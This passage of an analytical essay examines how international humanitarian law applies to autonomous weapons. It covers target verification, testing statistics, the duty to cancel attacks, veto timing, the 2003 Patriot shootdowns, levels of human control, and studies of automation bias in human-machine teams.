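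Control of this kind depends on accurate information. In May 1999 an American aircraft dropped a satellite-guided bomb on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The bomb worked properly, but the Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process did not catch the mistake. Ekelhof draws a related distinction, which Sari quotes, between following the procedure and obeying the law. Staff may formally establish a positive identification from a single source of intelligence, even if that source does not show whether the object is a lawful target.

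Before launching an autonomous weapon, people can approve armoured vehicles as a category, build the target profile and decide how close a match must be, but they cannot positively identify the vehicle it will strike, because the weapon has not found it yet. Wood's comparison with artillery is weakest here, and an anti-tank mine is a closer parallel, because a gunner normally aims at a place that someone has already connected with a target.

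How much this matters depends on the weapon. Sari contrasts two weapons modelled on real Israeli systems. The Harpy, a loitering munition, searches an area for radar emissions and compares them with a stored library of enemy air-defence radars. If it finds a match, it dives at the source, and if the radar switches off, it abandons the attack. The signal that triggers the strike also identifies the object as an enemy radar, so there is little chance of misidentifying it. The other weapon is a hypothetical version of the SPICE-250, a guided bomb that recognises targets from camera images. This version searches for several kinds of military vehicle, ranks those it finds and divides its attacks among them. It uses learned visual features as a proxy for military status, and civilian vehicles may share those features. The ten munitions in the invented case carry a similar risk if they recognise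 armoured vehicles by their shape.

Sari concludes that a commander cannot finish verifying a target at activation. The duty to verify, in Article 57(2)(a)(i), applies to the particular object that the weapon will hit. This involves gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the object's legal status, and confirming that this is the object about to be struck. Where the weapon selects its own target, at least the confirmation has to happen after launch. If the law required people to make every such assessment themselves, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, and neither the ICRC nor most states go that far. Sari would therefore let machines carry out part of the verification, while commanders remain bound by the duty. He argues that Article 57 specifies who owes the duty but not what instruments they may use.

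One answer to Sari preserves more of the commander's role. If everything that could trigger the weapon in an area is a lawful target, the commander does not need to know which object it will strike. A patch of sea that contains only enemy warships would meet this condition, but on a road through farmland the commander has to rely on the machine's ability to tell one vehicle from another. The states drafting rules in 2026 were also divided over whether judgements made before launch can be enough.

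### What testing, training and review have to supply

To set sensible limits, a commander needs to know how often the weapon mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one, and in what conditions. Testers have to find this out, and trainers have to teach it to commanders. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate such a weapon without knowing what else in the area could trigger it. A commander taught only what the weapon does well could not meet that standard.

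Test results hold only for conditions like those of the test. The Technology and Society article reproduces an experiment in which an image-recognition program identified a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine in their normal positions, but failed when they were at unusual angles. Overturned vehicles are rare in ordinary traffic but common enough in war. The article adds that engineers did not know how to predict such errors. This evidence is from 2019, and image recognition has improved a great deal since then, so it is a poor guide to the error rate of a current weapon. However, it is still difficult to test for conditions that nobody has thought of.

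The article proposes strict certification instead of a ban. An autonomous weapon would have to identify targets and respond to unexpected events significantly better than people in similar circumstances. People sometimes misidentify targets. In 1994 American fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two of their own army's helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident. A weapon could make mistakes and still do better than people, but certifying it would require a fair comparison in the conditions where it would be used.

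Enemies will try to create conditions in which an autonomous weapon performs poorly. They may feed its sensors false signals, hack its software or disguise their vehicles, which is why the ICRC regards autonomous weapons as inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. An enemy who captures a munition can also look for whatever confuses it, so the weapon's error rate might rise after testing even though nobody has altered it.

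Software updates cause a different problem, because six hundred successful tests of one version do not show how often the next version will fail. An army that updates its target recognition every month therefore needs to repeat much of the testing every month. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) consider weapons that keep learning in the field and might alter their own programming. They conclude that armed forces almost certainly could not do the testing required before fielding them. Wood, a leading defender of autonomous weapons, excludes such weapons from his defence, and the ICRC, a leading critic, thinks they would probably be indiscriminate by nature.

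States also have to carry out the tests and reviews. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged governments to keep the GGE draft's requirement for tests in "realistic and variable operational environments". Such tests need ranges, vehicles and skilled staff. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing to cut its staff roughly in half. Few states are known to have a standing procedure for weapons reviews, although more than 170 are party to Additional Protocol I. Others may review weapons without saying so, but a commander who receives an imported munition cannot assume that anyone has checked it for the uses their own army intends.

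### The invented case in numbers

Suppose testers have shown the munition 600 civilian vehicles and it has not mistaken any of them for an armoured vehicle. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of 600 correct results is (1 − *p*)^600, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the munition misidentifies no more than about one civilian vehicle in 200.

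The commander also needs to know how many civilian vehicles the munitions will come across. If there are *n* vehicles and the chance of mistakenly striking each one is *p*, the chance of at least one mistaken strike is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table uses 0.5% for *p*, the highest error rate that is plausible given the test results.

| Civilian vehicles in the area | Chance of at least one mistaken strike | Average number of mistaken strikes | Error-free tests needed to bring the chance down to 5% |
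|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 26% | 0.3 | About 3,500 |
| 300 | 78% | 1.5 | About 17,500 |

These figures show how limits on area and time give a commander control. If the 60 vehicles are spread evenly, halving the search area halves the number that the munitions encounter and reduces the chance of a mistaken strike from 26% to 14%, without any improvement to the weapon.

The calculation depends on several assumptions. It treats 0.5% as the error rate, although this is only the upper limit and the true rate may be far lower. It assumes that the munitions assess each vehicle once, and that the test conditions resembled those of the battle. It also assumes that errors are independent, so that a mistake about one vehicle does not change the chance of a mistake about the next. That is doubtful for weapons that share software. If one munition mistakes a certain model of tractor for an armoured vehicle,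 the other nine may do so too, and a column with many such tractors could suffer several strikes at once. The test results also need to be independent, and showing the munition the same 20 vehicles 30 times each produces 600 results but much less evidence than 600 different vehicles would.

A 26% risk of a mistaken strike does not by itself make the attack unlawful. Under the proportionality rule, a commander might accept that risk to stop an armoured force that was about to overrun a town. The attacker must also be sufficiently sure that what the weapon hits is a military target, and Sari finds that states disagree about how sure the attacker must be. Norway's military manual requires that a target be more likely than not lawful, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty.

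The number of civilian vehicles also affects this test. Suppose the area contains five enemy armoured vehicles and the munitions find them all. On average, about 6% of the strikes would be mistaken if 60 civilian vehicles were present, and about 23% if there were 300. The attack with 300 present would still meet Norway's standard, but it would be hard to call that level of accuracy reasonable certainty. A weapon can therefore be accurate enough for one area but not for another, even if its error rate per civilian vehicle is the same in both.

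### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Suppose the commander launches with 60 civilian vehicles in the area, and 15 minutes later the column of refugees raises the number to 300. The munitions still work as they did in the tests and stay within the permitted area and time. But the chance of a mistaken strike, on the same assumptions, has risen from 26% to 78%.

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended once it becomes apparent that the attack would be unlawful. A judgement made at launch may satisfy this duty, depending on what it covered. If reports had already suggested that refugees might come this way, the commander should have assessed the attack on the basis of 300 vehicles and launched only if the risk was acceptable at that number. The arrival of the column would then change little, because the commander had already taken it into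 account.

If nobody could have foreseen the column, the commander weighed the risk to 60 vehicles but not the risk to 300. That judgement may have been sound, but it cannot show that the attack is still lawful. The duty to cancel exists for this situation. The ICRC likewise says that instructions given before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own. Good limits make the duty less likely to arise, since a five-minute search would have ended before the refugees appeared, but they do not discharge the duty once it has arisen.

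A commander could try to include the response in the limits, for instance by programming the munitions to stop if they count more than 100 vehicles. Sari discusses a broader version, in which a weapon breaks off whenever it detects a risk to civilians. The weapon would then not have to weigh harm against advantage, but it would be much less useful, because civilian property is present almost everywhere. The ICRC does not accept that a technical safeguard fulfils the duty by itself. A vehicle count might still have protected the refugees in this case, and counting vehicles is easier than telling a tractor from an armoured carrier, but such a limit would help only against dangers that the programmer had thought of.

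#### The reply that the duty covers only what is feasible

Defenders can reply that the law does not demand the impossible. Artillery crews cannot call back a shell if a bus turns into the target area, and this does not make artillery unlawful. The treaty's wording, that an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended", does not mention feasibility, but the ICRC's statement of the customary rule requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend it. If the munitions have no communications link, the commander can do nothing once they are in the air. And if nobody is watching the road, the danger to the refugees never becomes apparent to anyone who could act on it.

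The first part of this reply is correct about the moment the refugees arrived. But the commander chose the weapon earlier, when other options may have been open. In the ICRC's view, the duty to take precautions may require an attacker to prefer an autonomous weapon that allows rapid intervention to one that does not. If the unit also had munitions with a working link, the commander has to explain why it was not feasible to use them. Enemy jamming could be a good explanation. Whether an operator with a link would stop the weapon in time is a separate problem.

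The argument from ignorance is weaker, because accepting it would let commanders reduce their legal duties by not looking. The ICRC holds that attackers must keep collecting information during an attack as far as feasible, so a decision not to watch the area would itself need justification.

The comparison with artillery becomes less convincing the longer a weapon searches. A shell that searches a small patch of ground for a few seconds leaves hardly any time for refugees to arrive, or for anyone to react if they do. A weapon that searches for forty minutes leaves enough time for both.

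### Only targets that are military by nature

In August 2026 the ICRC asked the GGE to set a further limit by restricting the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Under this limit, judgements made at launch would stay valid for longer. Earlier versions of the chair's text included the restriction, but the draft report of July 2026 left it out.

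Some objects, such as a hotel where troops are staying or a civilian lorry that an army has borrowed, become military objectives only through their location, purpose or use. A commander may judge such an object correctly at launch, but its status may change before the attack. This is much less likely with a tank, which is military by nature. The ICRC argues that objects of this kind are also easier for sensors to recognise, because fewer civilian objects resemble them.

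The restriction would have a military disadvantage. An army could not use autonomous weapons against the requisitioned lorries that supply an enemy's front line, although existing law allows attacks on those lorries while the enemy is using them. The army could still attack the lorries with weapons for which a person chooses each target, so the disadvantage would be greatest where distance or jamming made such weapons ineffective.

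The restriction would change nothing in the invented case, because the commander has already chosen armoured vehicles as targets. A munition could still mistake a tractor for one of them. Another ICRC proposal would allow autonomous weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Under that rule, the commander could not have launched the munitions even with 60 civilian vehicles in the area.

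## Supervision and intervention after activation

The commander's limits could not protect refugees who entered the search area without warning, but a person watching the attack might. This is why a human is kept "on the loop", as a supervisor who can veto a strike, redirect the weapon or shut it down. The weapon keeps much of its speed, and the supervisor can still cancel or suspend an attack that has become unlawful.

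The law sets no explicit minimum for what a supervisor must be able to do. In *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, McFarland argues that people must be able to intervene enough to meet whatever obligations they normally bear in the operation. For the commander in the invented case, these include the duty to cancel or suspend the attack.

### What a veto needs

The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) lists three things a supervisor needs: awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a communication link or physical controls. Awareness depends heavily on the display. A close-up picture may confirm that a vehicle is armoured without showing civilians passing beside it.

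The supervisor also needs authority to stop the strike. Having to ask a superior first takes time, and a supervisor who expects to be punished for sparing a real target may hesitate.

These conditions must all hold at once, since a clear display is useless if the operator's command cannot reach the weapon. The ICRC considers supervision and the ability to deactivate a weapon "absolute minimum requirements", but not a complete solution, partly because supervisors tend to trust the machine too readily.

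### The time available for a veto

Suppose the ten munitions in the invented case are linked to one operator. When a munition finds a match for its target profile, it sends the operator a picture and attacks 15 seconds later unless the operator vetoes the strike. The signal takes 2 seconds in each direction, and the operator needs 9 seconds to look and decide. The veto arrives after 13 seconds, with 2 seconds to spare, so an operator who looked away for 3 seconds would be too late. These times are only illustrative, but they show how little slack there may be.

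If a second munition sends an alert at the same moment, the operator decides about the first after 11 seconds and about the second after 20. The second veto arrives after 22 seconds, 7 seconds too late. Each further alert adds 9 seconds to the time needed.

| Simultaneous alerts | Time until the last veto arrives | Time to decide about each, if all vetoes must arrive within 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
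| 1 | 13 seconds | 11 seconds |
| 2 | 22 seconds | 5.5 seconds |
| 5 | 49 seconds | 2.2 seconds |
| 10 | 94 seconds | 1.1 seconds |

The operator can handle two alerts if they come at least 7 seconds apart. If ten alerts came at random times over the 40 minutes, there would be about a 23% chance that at least two came closer together than that. But a swarm's alerts are unlikely to be random, because several munitions may reach the same road together, or similar tractors may trigger several alerts at once. The operator could therefore be busiest when the most civilians are present.

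An army could assign ten operators to the ten munitions, but it would lose much of the labour saving that makes swarms attractive. A longer window would help, although a moving vehicle might escape. A single command that suspends all ten munitions looks more promising, because it takes 13 seconds however many alerts there are. The operator could use it when the refugees arrive, but it would also spare any enemy armour in the area. The operator would need a view of the whole area to know when to use it, and ten separate close-ups might not provide one.

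In missile defence the operator usually sits near the weapon, so there is little signal delay, but the time available to intervene depends on the attack. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 4.5 kilometres in 15 seconds, and an enemy can fire several at once. Ballistic missiles can leave more time. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of 3 to 7 minutes for two Iraqi types, though part of that passes before a radar detects the missile. A mistaken veto is also more serious here, because it may kill the people the weapon is defending.

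### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it, and an operator can also abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. He considers direct human control of each step too slow and complex against ballistic missiles, but had warned the Army for years against relying on the automatic mode.

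During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. The first was a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent an electronic signal to check whether it was a friendly aircraft and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired, killing both airmen.

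The British inquiry found many contributory causes. The Patriot computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. If the battery's crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement.

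One minute is four times as long as the window in the invented case. The crew had the authority to hold fire but no information that contradicted the symbol on the screen. A longer window would have helped only because the aircraft was about to change course.

After this shooting, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Hawley recounts that units switched their launchers to standby but left the system in automatic mode. On 2 April radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them. A launcher fired automatically as soon as it was ready and destroyed an American F/A-18, killing its pilot, Nathan White.

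A veto was available in this case, but the director either did not know or did not remember that the order would lead to a shot. Central Command found that soldiers had violated launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for failing to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and based on hindsight, because he believed the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

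The evidence on the Tornado is less clear. Hawley attributes both shootings to the Army's reliance on automatic operation, but the Ministry of Defence says the crew launched the missile themselves. If the Ministry's account is right, a person approved that shot, and the case shows that human approval can fail, just as a human veto can.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged that Patriot's "largely automatic" operation suited heavy missile attacks but not this war. Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while allied aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. With about 60 Patriot units deployed, units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a tiny error rate could lead a unit to fire on one. The units probably hit all nine missiles, which the board considered a substantial success. But the U.S. Army Research Laboratory calculated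 that two of Patriot's eleven engagements (18%) were against friendly aircraft.

The board recommended more operator oversight, with changes to the software, displays and training to support it. Such oversight depends on operators' skill and alertness. The Army admitted in a briefing that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had let some of the skills for tracking aircraft atrophy, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). An Army general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

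The U.S. Army said in 2004 that it had begun to change Patriot's hardware, software and tactics, so these failures do not show how the current system performs. They are still useful evidence about supervision, because better software alone does not make a crew more alert or a display easier to understand.

### When the link fails

A lost link can leave a supervisor unable to see what the weapon is doing, unable to intervene, or both. This is an everyday problem in the war in Ukraine, where both armies jam the radio signals that carry video from a drone to its pilot and commands back to the drone. Some units use drones connected to the pilot by a fibre-optic cable that unwinds as they fly. Radio jamming does not affect the cable, but the cable can snag and limits the drone's range. Others use drones that can finish an attack without a link. The pilot marks a target on the screen, software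 follows it in the camera image, and the drone steers itself into the target if the signal drops.

A person has chosen the target, so such a drone is not an autonomous weapon, but the pilot can no longer stop the attack. If soldiers climb out of the marked vehicle to surrender, nobody can turn the drone away. When this loss of control is limited to the last few seconds of flight, it is much like firing a shell. But if the software is allowed to choose another target when it loses the first, the drone becomes an autonomous weapon with nobody on the loop.

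Whoever programs a supervised weapon must decide in advance whether it will carry on, wait for the signal to return, or abandon the attack if the link fails. Suppose the enemy starts jamming just as the refugees enter the search area. If the munitions carry on, the commander can no longer veto a strike that might hit the refugees. Abandoning the attack is safer for the refugees, but it teaches the enemy that it can protect its tanks with a jammer.

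The ICRC notes that civilian standards for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars require a means of deactivation or a fail-safe. Armies have a reason to resist the same rule, because an enemy may try to trigger a weapon's fail-safe, which is not normally a concern with a factory robot. Supervision is therefore least dependable against an enemy with good jammers. It is more reliable for a ship's gun, whose crew can use a physical switch, than for a munition many kilometres away.

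### Levels of supervision

Noel Sharkey, who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, would reject a time-limited veto even if the communications link worked. His *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) ranks control in five levels, from a person who deliberates about each target to a weapon that attacks without human involvement, and places a time-limited veto at level 4.

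He draws on psychology's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow deliberation. Under time pressure, people rely on automatic thinking, so they suppress doubt and invent a coherent story from whatever they can see. An operator may mistake people loading rakes onto a lorry for fighters loading rifles. A man firing a rifle may look hostile, although a wider view would show him shooting at a wolf among his goats.

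Sharkey also has an argument that does not depend on psychology. When there is doubt, international humanitarian law presumes that a person is a civilian, and it makes a similar presumption about objects such as houses and schools. But with a time-limited veto, the attack goes ahead unless somebody objects, so an undecided operator in effect permits it. Designers could reduce this problem by making the weapon hold fire when it identifies a target with low confidence. That would not help when it assigns high confidence to a wrong identification, as the Patriot computer did with the Tornado.

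The guidelines make no exception for missile defence, but a ship's crew can rarely deliberate about each incoming missile. The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini propose matching the level of control to the weapon and its use. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* contains the fullest account of their model, in which control has three functions. People must prevent a malfunction from causing unlawful harm, remain answerable for violations, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives.

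States would agree on rules such as "if the weapon and its use have these properties, then this level of control is required". The properties concern what the weapon does, where it operates and how it works. Levels 1 and 2 would apply by default, and lower levels of control would apply only where states had agreed on an exception. Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making are all reasons for more control, because they make a weapon harder to predict.

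| Level | The person's part | Sharkey | Amoroso and Tamburrini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberates about a target and starts the attack | Ideal | Default |
| 2 | Chooses from targets that a program suggests | Acceptable with enough time and attention to deliberate | Default |
| 3 | Approves a target that a program has selected | Unacceptable | Possible for targets already chosen during planning, or for people and crewed vehicles where no civilians are present |
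| 4 | Can veto an attack | Unacceptable | Possible for weapons that only defend against objects |
| 5 | None after activation | Unacceptable | Unacceptable, unless the area and time are so narrow that the choice of target is reliably a person's |

Amoroso and Tamburrini changed Sharkey's description of level 4 from a person with "restricted time to veto" to one who "retains the power to override" the weapon. The person has just as little time when a missile is approaching, though the new wording sounds stronger. In an earlier report, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, they acknowledged this difficulty and suggested that defences too fast for people to follow might need a special regime. One of the report's ideas was a display that uses colour to show how closely an incoming object resembles a known projectile.

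That report would have allowed level 4 for weapons that defend "human-occupied sites or vehicles", which could include a gun that fires at people who approach a base. The later article limits the exception to defence against objects. The limit matters because an approaching person may be a civilian, a deserter or a soldier who wants to surrender, and a few seconds are rarely enough to tell which.

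The ten munitions in the invented case would not qualify for any of these exceptions. They are offensive, loitering weapons that search for crewed vehicles in a place where civilians may appear. An operator would have to choose each vehicle, so the munitions would no longer be autonomous weapons. The search area and time are also hard to describe as narrow enough for level 5.

Britain's experience with the Brimstone missile gives this strict default some support. Amoroso and Tamburrini report that an early version, which searched for targets inside a box set by the operator, was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force had the missile modified so that a person could select the target with a laser. The example shows that at least one user found such autonomy unsuitable for a particular war, but it does not show that the law forbade it everywhere.

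The model's main weakness is political. It allows nothing below level 2 without international agreement, so states that already own supervised defences would have to accept a prohibition and then negotiate exceptions to it. These states would have to concede less under the ICRC's proposal, which bans anti-personnel and unpredictable autonomous weapons and restricts the rest.

### From ship defence to attacks in towns

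Advocates of autonomous weapons reply that armed forces have long used Phalanx and similar defences, although nobody can review each shot. In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), the United States told the GGE that militaries had already used autonomy "sensibly" to select and engage targets. It also described an aircraft system that takes control from the pilot to avoid hitting the ground, then returns it. Advocates argue that if these machines are acceptable, the law cannot require a person to review every action a machine takes.

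This is a good reply to anyone who demands a review of every shot by every weapon. But the collision-avoidance system does not choose anyone to kill, and people accept ship defences because of the conditions in which they are used. An incoming missile carries no people, and few civilian objects approach a ship the way a missile does. The crew can often warn other traffic to keep clear, and they may die if they wait too long.

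Patriot worked well against ballistic missiles, but when conditions changed it became dangerous to friendly aircraft, which its computer sometimes misidentified as missiles. A town presents a similar problem because it contains many objects that are not targets, some of which may match the target profile. Refugees on tractors also lack the agreed corridors and identification equipment available to aircraft, although both safeguards failed to protect the Tornado.

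Some defensive weapons also operate in towns. An active protection system shoots at rockets aimed at the vehicle that carries it, and its fragments may hit people in the street. The advocates' reply applies fairly well here, because nobody could review the shot in time to save the crew. Before switching the system on, the commander still has to judge whether the danger to passers-by would be excessive.

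The argument for a 15-second window on a ship applies poorly to munitions that search for vehicles in a town. A ship's crew have 15 seconds because a missile is approaching, whereas the operator in the hypothetical case has 15 seconds because somebody programmed the munitions that way. The army could lengthen the window or require approval for each strike. Either change might let some targets escape, and a tank that escaped might later kill the army's soldiers. The commander has to weigh that military disadvantage against the danger to civilians, and in many attacks will have time to do so.

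## Human-machine teams that choose targets together

Militaries can have a machine propose a target and wait for a person to approve it before attacking. A supervisor with a veto, by contrast, has to stop an attack that the machine has already begun. In an example that War on the Rocks takes from Scharre, one operator sends a group of uncrewed aircraft to search an area. When the aircraft find something, they recommend a classification for the operator to confirm, and they need a second authorisation before they fire.

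If the commander in the invented case used the ten munitions this way, somebody would look at each vehicle before a strike, and the munitions would no longer be autonomous weapons. The case for human-machine teams is therefore partly a defence of military AI and partly a reason to do without full autonomy.

### The centaur argument

In *Human-Machine Combat Teaming*, Scharre (2015) took the idea of human-machine teams from "centaur chess", in which a person and a computer play on the same side. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, had made such teams central to the Pentagon's plan for keeping a technological lead. In a passage that *Conscientious Centaurs* quotes, Scharre predicts that the best systems will combine the precision of automation with the flexibility of human intelligence.

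His fullest statement is the article "Centaur Warfighting" (2016), which calls the choice between humans and automation a false one. Scharre distinguishes three jobs that people do in existing weapon systems. They operate the weapon, judge whether using it is right, and act as a fail-safe if it malfunctions. Machines can often take over the first job and do it faster, but Scharre wants people to keep the other two.

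One of his examples is C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. Software detects and tracks the incoming rounds and keeps the gun from firing near friendly aircraft, and a person can also withhold fire. An accident happens only if both safeguards fail. According to Scharre (2018), they should seldom fail together because machines and people have different kinds of accident. A machine may be better at a narrow task but fail badly outside the conditions it was designed for, while people are more adaptable.

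This reasoning depends on the two checks being independent. If the software misidentifies one object in 100 and the person overlooks one in 100 of its errors, together they let through one error in 10,000 objects. If the person instead accepts 60 of every 100 of the software's errors, the team lets through 60 in 10,000. That is fewer than the 100 the software would make alone, but 60 times as many as with independent checks.

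The UK Ministry of Defence developed a similar argument in *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), a note to guide planning up to 2035. The Ministry described a 2005 chess tournament open to any mix of people and computers. Two American amateurs with three computers won, ahead of grandmasters with strong machines, and the former world champion Garry Kasparov credited their better process for working with the computers.

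The chess analogy is dated, because chess programs are now so strong that a human partner seldom improves their play. The Ministry's own rule of thumb is a sounder basis. The easier it is to write down a task's rules, measures of success and identifying features, the better a machine will do it. These are easy to write down for chess but hard for an assault in a city, where, in the Ministry's example, someone must decide whether the figure with a gun is a combatant or a child who has picked one up. The Ministry expected people to keep such tasks longest. But its note covered only narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, and it accepted that its assumptions would not hold once machines had general intelligence. Today's general-purpose models handle far more context than the systems of 2018, so an army that relies on the Ministry's division of labour should check it again.

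### How a team would meet the two legal objections

A human-machine team is meant to answer both versions of the compliance objection. The person interprets scenes that the machine may not be able to, and judges the particular vehicle at the time of the strike, which cannot be done through limits set before launch. The accountability objection also looks weaker, because a particular person approved the strike and had information about it at the time. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) derived their three functions of human control from the objections to autonomous weapons.

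These answers work only if approving a target involves judging it. The campaign group Article 36 gives the example of an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on, without judging anything. The UK Ministry of Defence saw a subtler danger, that software might filter information until only one choice looked rational, and the operator would then have "the illusion of a human made decision".

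In a lecture reported in Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*, Scharre illustrated moral judgement with an experience from his time as a soldier, when a little girl was spotting for the enemy. He believes a robot programmed to follow the laws of war would have fired at her, because the law permitted it and a machine could not distinguish what is legal from what is right.

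In that story people show mercy towards someone they may lawfully attack, which neither legal objection requires. But Scharre was there himself, and an officer at a screen who received only coordinates and a classification as an enemy scout would have had less reason to hesitate. Whether a team preserves this kind of judgement depends on how much the person who approves the strike knows about the scene.

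### Experiments on advice and approval

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. Either would undermine a human-machine team, but automation bias matters more here because it leaves the machine's errors uncorrected.

Mary Cummings, the former Navy pilot who later wrote the article in Technology and Society, studied the problem in a simulation in the early 2000s. Participants redirected Tomahawk missiles in flight towards targets that had just appeared, while a computer recommended what to do. They tended to accept its advice, and their decisions became significantly less accurate when the advice was wrong. Participants matched missiles to targets that others had chosen, so the result applies more to using weapons under time pressure than to recognising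 civilians.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, came closer to that problem. Their participants played drone operators, and the researchers first reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, half with a symbol for enemies and half with one for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, which they could change before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot introduced itself as fallible, but the researchers did not tell participants that its advice was random.

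| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Accuracy before the advice | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |
| Accuracy if they had always given way to it (calculated) | About 28% | About 35% |

The last row follows from the study's design, in which the robot disagreed in half the trials regardless of who was right. Its objections were therefore wrong whenever the participant had been right, which was about 72% of the time in the laboratory. Participants would have done best to ignore the robot, and the online group did only slightly better than people who always gave way to it. When the robot agreed, almost nobody changed their answer.

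Participants took care over killing, and changed their minds less often when they had first identified an image as civilian. Those who kept their first answer when the robot disagreed had been more confident from the start. But participants overall were only about 55% confident on average, and they thought the robot was better at the task than they were.

This was not necessarily irrational, because participants had no way to discover that an adviser was useless. The image no longer showed the symbol, and they never learned whether an answer had been correct. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reviews earlier experiments that found feedback makes a difference. In one, participants sorted faulty items from good ones with an automated aid and saw the true answer after each decision. Across such studies, people trusted an accurate machine more than an inaccurate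 one. Factories can provide this feedback routinely, but in war nobody may ever establish who was in a burned-out lorry, so an operator could approve bad recommendations for months without learning to distrust them.

#### Knowledge of AI, and soldiers as subjects

Neither of Holbrook's groups consisted of soldiers, and training might change how much people rely on AI. Horowitz, who helped to formulate the three components of meaningful human control, and Lauren Kahn studied how knowledge of AI affects that reliance in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as their own side's or an adversary's, then let them revise their answers after receiving advice said to come from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined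 to over-rely on it, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. This suggests that a short introduction to an AI system could make an operator perform worse by replacing suspicion with misplaced confidence.

The strongest evidence for the defenders of human-machine teams comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares people at the United States Military Academy with the general public. The military group had better calibrated views of AI and was less susceptible to automation bias. The researchers describe this as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and conclude that an army's wish to adopt AI need not lead it to use flawed systems.

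The finding limits how far anyone can apply Holbrook's percentages to armed forces. It does not show that training caused the difference, because the academy selects its students and they differ from the public in other ways. Study participants also do not face the fatigue or fear of a long campaign. The researchers also point out that senior officers, as well as biased operators, may create risks from AI advice through their decisions about how an organisation uses the software. An experiment on individuals would miss the effects of those decisions.

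*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), a field study published a few months earlier, tested the person's other contribution, moral judgement. Sixty-two American military cadets worked for three months in a simulated command centre, 41 with a humanoid robot as adviser and 21 with a human one. Afterwards each cadet considered a hypothetical war and chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians. The adviser then recommended the option with the fewest deaths overall, which sacrificed all the civilians.

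About half of the cadets moved towards that option, 20 of the 41 with a robot adviser and 10 of the 21 with a human one. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, and 28 of those 30 changed their answer again, 16 of them back to their original answer.

The near-identical figures suggest that the cadets were no more submissive to a machine than to a human colleague. That is somewhat reassuring about automation bias, but less so about whether a person can act as an independent moral check, because so many judgements changed with the latest advice. The study had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers simply because they were asked again. Advice is also easier to recognise when an adviser argues openly for sacrificing civilians than when software ranks one building above another.

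### Whether the team beats its members

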